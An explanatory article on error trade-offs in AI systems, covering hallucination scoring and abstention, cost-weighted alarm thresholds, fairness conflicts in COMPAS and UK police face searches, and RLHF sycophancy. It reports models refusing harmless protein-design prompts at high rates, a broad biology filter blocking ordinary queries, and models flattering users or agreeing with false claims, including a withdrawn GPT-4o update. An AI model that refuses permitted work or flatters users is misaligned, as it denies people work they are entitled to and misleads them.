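On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so the first ranking mostly reflected how often each model guessed.

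This makes the incentive clear but doesn't prove that the incentive caused the guessing. Proving that would require an experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of grading, and the article doesn't include one.

### Answering only above a threshold

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right should give it if

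c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold t of 0.75 as 2, but a penalty of 2 would make the threshold two thirds. An equivalent scheme gives t points for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer.

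Penalties for wrong answers are old, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty rule, which they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice. Without a stated rule, one model may guess more often than another only because it answers as if the penalty were lower.

Their experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. The researchers ran this on four leading models of the time in February 2026, with no scoring rule in the question. The error rates below are calculated from their published scores, so they are approximate:

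| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who watches only accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of one point per error, all four scored higher with the safeguard, even though the questions didn't mention the penalty.

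When the questions did state the rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The experiment therefore shows that a system that adapts to the stated rule loses no accuracy, but it does not show that declining can raise accuracy.

The models also remained overconfident. They generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

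### Do models follow the stated threshold?

A model can decline more often without comparing its confidence to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. On up to 40% of questions, depending on the version, the model's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. For example, a model might decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one.

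Models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain why they guess. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

A program outside the model can instead apply the threshold, by estimating the model's confidence and withholding answers whose estimated confidence is below t. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of questions answered. But when Moon adjusted the confidence estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, this method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than telling the model it could abstain.

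These were small models, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. But Moon cites earlier work in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when told to answer whenever it was more than 10% sure. Stating a threshold is therefore a good way to test whether a model can adjust its caution, but it doesn't give the model that ability. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely specify one.

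### Valid text and all valid text

A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure also withholds some true answers. A separate line of theory addresses this trade-off between producing only valid text and being able to produce all of it.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a "language" as any infinite set of valid strings. An adversary picks one such language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. At each step, the generator must produce a new string from the same language. It never sees an invalid string or learns whether its own outputs were valid.

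Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that, for most interesting lists of candidate languages, it is impossible to learn which one the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is still possible for every countable list. For each list, some generator makes only finitely many mistakes and from then on produces only new, valid strings.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how both results can be true. The candidates are "all whole numbers" and, for every possible starting point, "all whole numbers from that point upwards". Suppose the lowest number revealed so far is −7 and the highest is 12. The generator can output 13, 14 and so on, because these belong to every candidate that fits. However many numbers are revealed, they never rule out that the language starts at the lowest one. If the language is "all whole numbers", this generator's outputs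 are always valid, but it misses infinitely many valid numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better generator could achieve both validity and full coverage. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most lists none can. Their result applies to every list on which learning the language is impossible, and to a broad class of generators that includes any system producing text one word at a time. It still holds if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing. Charikar (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also found that the trade-off is inherent, using a related definition of coverage.

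The impossibility depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator that also sees invalid examples can achieve both aims for any countable list. In the number example, learning that −8 is invalid is enough to resolve the ambiguity. They suggest that human feedback after the first stage of training may reduce hallucination because it shows the model what not to produce.

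Requiring a generator to produce every valid string is also a strict test. Later work ranks the strings by preference and measures the share of top-ranked strings that a generator produces. By this measure, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still cover half the language. Half is the maximum because the adversary can reveal the other half first.

Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines, so that a string counts only if the generator produces it in time. They show that, for some lists, any generator that eventually stops hallucinating can have its timely coverage driven to zero, however generous the deadlines. A generator that keeps making errors at an ever lower rate can still reach timely coverage of one half, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. For example, if the string ranked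 i is due by step i², the number of errors has to grow at least about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, which is around 1,000 errors in the first million outputs, ignoring constant factors.

The errors are useful because the generator cannot tell a small language from a larger one that contains it until the adversary reveals more. Occasional risky outputs let it cover some of the larger language in time, but they are errors if the smaller language is correct.

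These results show that requiring zero errors can reduce coverage far more than allowing very few. They don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong, because they are all worst-case results about an adversary and an unlimited sequence of outputs.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers argue that language models must hallucinate, and one version of the argument relies on the theory of computation. According to *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Xu and colleagues argued that for any language model one can define a world in which it gives infinitely many wrong answers. Suzuki and colleagues replied that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare, and that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring their probability as close to zero as desired. The reply seems right in practice, because the original argument doesn't establish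 how often users would encounter those errors.

Kalai and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. In a talk of the same title, Santosh Vempala, another author of the preprint, said that further training could in principle eliminate hallucinations.

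The counterexample is correct, but it answers very few questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid false answers by abstaining on every input, and studies how many questions it can still be guaranteed to answer. *Innovation* (2026) ties hallucination to a model's tendency to go beyond its training data, and describes the two as "two sides of the same coin" under certain assumptions.

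*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats a model as a compressed list of facts used to tell true claims from false ones. It proves that, when facts are rare among plausible claims, the most efficient use of limited memory is to be highly confident in some false claims as well, rather than to forget facts or abstain. This holds even with perfect data and optimal training.

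Suppose a million claims out of a trillion are true. By standard results on compressed lists, a list that accepts every true claim and no false ones needs about 21 bits per fact, while one that may also accept 1% of the false claims needs about 6.6. A system with only the smaller memory could still avoid all false answers by storing fewer than a third of the facts exactly and declining to answer about everything else. Guo and Li therefore show that hallucination is the efficient choice by their measure, but they don't show that it is unavoidable.

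Errors are therefore inevitable only for a system that has to answer. If the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday and the system has to name a date, no design can be right more than about one time in 365. Similarly, the error floor for invoices with a torn-off order number disappeared once the checker could pass them to a clerk. A model that can detect which people it has no data on could answer 80% of the birthday questions without error and decline the rest. A web search can supply some of the missing dates, but others aren't published anywhere.

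Real models are much worse at detecting which questions they would get wrong. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and was still wrong on 57% of those it answered.

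## Thresholds, unequal costs and averages over groups

A chatbot that answers only when it is more than 75% sure is applying a decision threshold. Systems that detect fraud, tumours or dangerous requests need one too. They estimate the probability that a case is positive, meaning that it has what they are looking for, and raise an alarm if that probability is above the threshold. The threshold chosen for use, called the operating point, determines the mix of false alarms and misses. The technology writer Weinberger stresses in *AI Outside In* that a person has to choose this mix, because the system cannot determine on its own which errors matter more.

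### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and right decisions cost nothing. For a case with probability p of being positive, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is cheaper if

(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

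Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19. A system that minimizes expected cost then raises an alarm whenever the chance of a positive exceeds 5%. For 1,000 cases that each have a 10% chance of being positive, raising an alarm on all of them produces 900 false alarms, at a cost of 900. Raising none produces 100 misses, at a cost of 1,900. The lower-cost policy is wrong on 90% of these cases, and every error is a false alarm. Just above the 5% threshold, there are about 19 false alarms for every true one. Most of the system's errors will therefore be false alarms by design, unless very many cases lie just below the threshold, where the misses add up.

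Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalizes the rule to cases where right decisions can also have costs or benefits. In one example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate card payment and loses the full amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Compared with the right decision, a false alarm on a payment of x dollars therefore costs 20 + 0.02x dollars, and a miss costs 20 + x dollars. The bank should refuse a $20 payment if the chance of fraud is above 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

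Standard training is designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Developers often shift this threshold by changing the mix of training examples. To get a threshold of 5%, they would keep only one in 19 of the negative examples. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities. If the costs change, the developer then only has to change the threshold. But this method depends on calibration. With a 5% threshold, a system that estimates 10% for cases that are positive 2% of the time will raise alarms that the costs don't justify.

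### When the outcome is rare

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 1% are positive. A system catches 95% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. The table compares it with a system that never raises an alarm, and weights a miss 19 times as heavily as a false alarm.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises alarms | 95 | 990 | 5 | 90% | 1,085 |
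| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99% | 1,900 |

The useless system is nine percentage points more accurate because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and there are 99 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a miss. The system that raises alarms has the lower total cost whenever a miss costs more than about 10.4 times as much as a false alarm (990/95).

Only about one alarm in eleven is right, even though the system catches 95% of positive cases. Someone who hears the 95% figure may think it is the chance that an alarm is right. If 10% of cases were positive instead of 1%, the same system would raise 950 true alarms and 900 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be right.

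### An error or a price?

Weinberger uses the airport body scanner as an example of false alarms that people choose to accept. Airports set the scanner to beep whenever there is any doubt, so most of the passengers it beeps at are harmless. A beep at a harmless passenger is a mistake, but stopping that passenger may still be the right decision given what the scanner can detect.

A cockroach that runs from every gust of air bears the costs of both its false alarms and its misses. At the airport, the passenger submits to the pat-down and everyone on the plane shares the benefit. The threshold rule does not specify whose costs to include in F, and the best threshold can change a lot depending on who is counted. Suppose a bank refuses a legitimate $1,000 payment and leaves the customer stranded, and that being stranded costs the customer $100, not the $20 the bank allows for it. Counting the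 full $100 raises the best threshold from about 4% to about 11%. The bank therefore refuses payments with a fraud risk between those two figures because it has left out part of the customer's cost.

If a better classifier could avoid a false alarm without missing more real cases, that false alarm is an ordinary removable error rather than a necessary trade-off, however much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

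### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters, but both can also block harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures this for protein design with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein, and differ only in the target. The harmless version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. The researchers gave each prompt five times to each of 19 models in May 2026, and a panel of three other language models classified most of the answers.

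Across all models, 20.0% of answers to harmless prompts were refusals. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 91.5%:

| Model | Refused: harmless | Refused: borderline | Refused: dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
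| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused one of 75 attempts, and the other five models in the table refused all of theirs. Grok 4.20 therefore matched the Claude models on openly harmful requests while refusing far fewer harmless ones, which suggests that the Claude models could avoid many of their needless refusals. Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, but it couldn't improve on the dual-use prompts because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them. Opus 4.7 may be harder to fool with disguised requests, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

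It is less clear that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones, and Grok 4.20 ranks first. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a vaccine developer might consider those refusals needless too.

The refusals are systematic. The four Claude models refused 10% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 84% of those about designing enzymes, and all of those about making a protein more stable (though there were only three prompts of that kind). The panel gave safety policy as the main reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a filter with a few standard replies rather than case-by-case judgement by the model.

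A month later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that pass some requests to a less capable model. It reported that these triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The average over all users could therefore be low even though the model failed almost completely for users with biology queries.

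Anthropic's reason for the broad filter was that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The threshold rule also supports a broad filter. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which could include many homework questions. In August 2026, however, a retrained filter cut the biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, and Anthropic reports that it still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests. Most of the earlier blocks were therefore probably not needed to catch misuse. Anthropic says the alternative to the broad filter was to delay general access by weeks or months. Users in other fields got most of the benefit of the earlier launch, while the unnecessary blocks fell on people with biology questions.

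Fable 5 still blocks dual-use requests from professional biologists. The text of a request may not distinguish a drug developer from someone building a weapon. Anthropic's remedy is to verify who is asking, which gives the system evidence that the text lacks.

### One setting for two groups

An average can also hide a group because the system was fitted to the average. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients use a blood pressure cuff that reads correctly, and 10% use one that reads 1 unit too low. The developers add a single correction, a, to every reading. The best value is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. The average squared error is

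0.9a² + 0.1(1 − a)².

Its derivative, 1.8a − 0.2(1 − a), is zero at a = 0.1. The squared error is then 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. The overall average is only 0.09, but 90% of it comes from the minority, who are 10% of the patients.

More data with the same mix of patients leaves the best compromise at 0.1. Giving both groups equal weight moves it to 0.5, where each group has a squared error of 0.25. This lowers the minority's error but raises the overall average error from 0.09 to 0.25.

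The conflict disappears if the system can use a separate correction for each cuff. For that, someone has to notice that the cuff matters, the input has to include the type of cuff or something that reveals it, and the model has to be flexible enough to use that information. Without the information, a more flexible model doesn't help, because the same reading could come from either cuff.

A separate correction also needs enough data. Suppose individual readings scatter around their group's average with a variance of 9, and the developers have n minority patients and 9n majority patients. A correction estimated from the minority alone has an expected squared error of 9/n for that group. The shared correction has an expected squared error of 0.81 + 9/(10n) for the same group, where 0.81 is its squared bias and the second term is smaller than 9/n because it averages over ten times as many patients.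 The two errors are equal at n = 10, and with fewer minority patients the shared correction is better even for the minority.

### A police face search

British police search the Police National Database for faces that resemble a photo of an unknown suspect. They ran 252,798 of these retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

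With no threshold, the right person was the top match in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold the software also returns a match for people who aren't in the database. The next table shows what happens when it returns only matches above a certain similarity score:

| Threshold | Right person found: everyone | Right person found: Black people | False match: everyone | False match: white people | False match: Black women |
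|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, few people face a false match rate close to the overall rate of 2.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches, but miss rates then differ between groups. The software finds 97.9% of Asian people who are in the database and 86.9% of Black people. Like the single correction for two cuffs, one threshold suits some groups better than others.

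A false match can harm someone whose photo is in the database by making them a suspect. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. Because the figures combine right and wrong matches, we can't tell from them how many useful leads were lost. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match. The forces that argued for the lower threshold gain from the extra matches, but people who are wrongly matched had no part in the decision.

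Better software can probably remove some of this gap. The police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec, the vendor, claimed to the trade publication Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought a replacement from another supplier and that the new software had no statistically significant bias.

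### When equal treatment has two meanings

Better software can't remove every gap between groups. Even when error rates are equal, an alarm is more likely to be correct in the group with the higher share of positives. Suppose the earlier system, which catches 95% of positives and flags 10% of negatives, has exactly these rates in two groups. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second are positive, about 9% of alarms are correct in the first group and 51% in the second.

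This conflict became public through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Supporters of the score replied that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate.

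Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both can be true. Consider n people, of whom a share p (the base rate) will be rearrested. FNR is the share of those people that the score misses, so it raises np(1 − FNR) true alarms. PPV is the share of alarms that are right, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every true one. Dividing the number of false alarms by the n(1 − p) people who won't be rearrested gives the false alarm rate:

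FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless there are no false alarms. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants were rearrested within two years. With a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, the false alarm rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, and the score missed 28% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 48% of the white defendants who were.

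Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score, y, in both groups.

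Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of positive people in it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Both groups have the same x and y. If p differs between them, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − y = 0, so y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score predicts every case perfectly. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

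The result also covers scores that use group membership, and human judges who estimate risks. Unlike in the example of the two cuffs, the conflict remains even if the system knows which group each person belongs to. But the size of the gap in false alarm rates depends on the quality of the predictions. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10% in both groups, the false alarm rates in the COMPAS example would be 10% and 6%.

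### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, find that with a small margin of error, many models have nearly equal FPR, FNR and PPV, even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova's formula allows this for the COMPAS base rates. For example, the two groups could have PPVs of 70% and 65%, FNRs of 45% and 40%, and FPRs of 25% and 21%, so no gap exceeds five points. Whether a real score can reach those figures depends on how predictable rearrest is. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which the conditions can come arbitrarily close to holding only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This is consistent with Bell and Bynum's finding because a five-point margin is not arbitrarily small.

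Others reject equal false alarm rates as a goal. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that equalising them requires a different threshold for each group. At some COMPAS scores, a court would have to detain white defendants and release Black defendants with the same estimated risk. If the court instead gave high-risk people money to help them, equal false alarm rates would still require a higher threshold for Black defendants, making the money harder for them to get.

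*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a group's false alarm rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group, as well as on the threshold. A higher rate may mean that the group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or that it has a higher base rate. On this view, the threshold should be set where the benefit of acting on one more person equals the cost. If the cost of a false alarm is the same in every group, and so is the cost of a miss, then the same threshold minimizes total cost in every group, and the error rates will usually differ between groups.

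This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of discrimination, but it doesn't make them harmless. Among defendants who would not have been rearrested, Black defendants still face a greater risk of detention than white defendants. Whether society should accept that depends on who should bear the harms of uncertainty, which can't be determined from the formula.

Another option is to replace equal error rates with a weaker condition. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) recommends calibration within each group together with equal AUROC, so that the score ranks people equally well in both groups. These two conditions are compatible. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) instead questions the calibration requirement and treats unfairness as a matter of wrongful discrimination rather than of statistics alone.

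All of these comparisons use rearrest as the correct answer. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing rather than crime.

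## Training on human approval

A chatbot trained on people's ratings learns from an imperfect stand-in, as a risk score trained on arrests does, because the ratings reflect what people like as well as what is true. If raters like to hear that they are right, the chatbot can become sycophantic, agreeing with users or praising them when it should correct them. The error has a known direction, towards whatever the user seems to believe.

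### From ratings to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on these choices so that it can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

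Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of pairs, the reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard result that ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for change. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.55/0.45)^β:

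| β | Agrees after training, if 50% before | If 10% before | If 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 40 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

With no penalty, the model always agrees, because the agreeable answer always scores higher. A slight bias in the raters therefore produces a near-constant error in the model.

Random mistakes by raters don't teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. If raters preferred correcting the user to agreeing in 55% of pairs, training on their ratings would make the model correct users almost every time, even though 45% of the ratings were wrong. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people measures a bias towards agreement more precisely but doesn't remove it.

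Developers can also use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, and the size of the raters' bias may then not matter. Suppose 10% of answers agree with the user and each of them scores above every correction. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then agree with the user 81% of the time, whether raters preferred agreement in 51% of pairs or 99%.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Average sycophancy across all prompts could therefore fall while it rises on a predictable minority of them.

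### What raters prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of ratings that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

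They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The apparent preference for agreement may therefore partly be a preference for fuller answers. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by choosing each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

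*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of ratings. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the figure was 52%. But agreeing is often right, and raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid.

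Cases where the user is wrong are more relevant. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, and in HH-RLHF, by 3.4, but less often in Community Alignment, by 2.3. So the bias depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may share the misconception. Chatbot Arena fits that pattern, though the three datasets also differ in other ways.

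Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models trained on such instructions wrongly agreed with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect. Among 20 random values, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

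### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

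OpenAI believes that the thumbs signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This early assessment didn't come from an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. The account is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a small shift in the combined reward can produce a large change in behaviour.

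### Sycophancy before any ratings

Most sycophancy may start before models are trained on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training for giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and flattering the user in personal advice. When the models had been trained only on next-word prediction and example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four and left one unchanged.

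The formula describes how training changes a tendency, not where it came from, so this doesn't contradict it. Human approval could also have influenced the models earlier, because many of the example answers came from larger models that had been trained on preferences. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out. Their models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is still unknown how much of the sycophancy in large commercial models comes from ratings.

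### How current models score

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that the best-known symptom of training on human approval, abandoning a correct answer when challenged, has largely disappeared in newer models. But the tendency to praise work more when the user likes it is now stronger than in the original research.

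Older headline figures for sycophancy are a poor guide. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported sycophancy in 58% of cases for models such as GPT-4o, but this included changes from a wrong answer to a right one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the SycEval benchmark, cites evidence that models respond quite differently when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

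Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it, so the models failed more often with users who were less likely to notice the error.

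Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) reports a similar pattern with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. A test that starts from a blank chat can therefore understate the error for an assistant that remembers its users.

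Personal advice is harder to score because the questions often have no factual answer. A 2026 study in *Science*, described in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

### Does accuracy have to cost approval?

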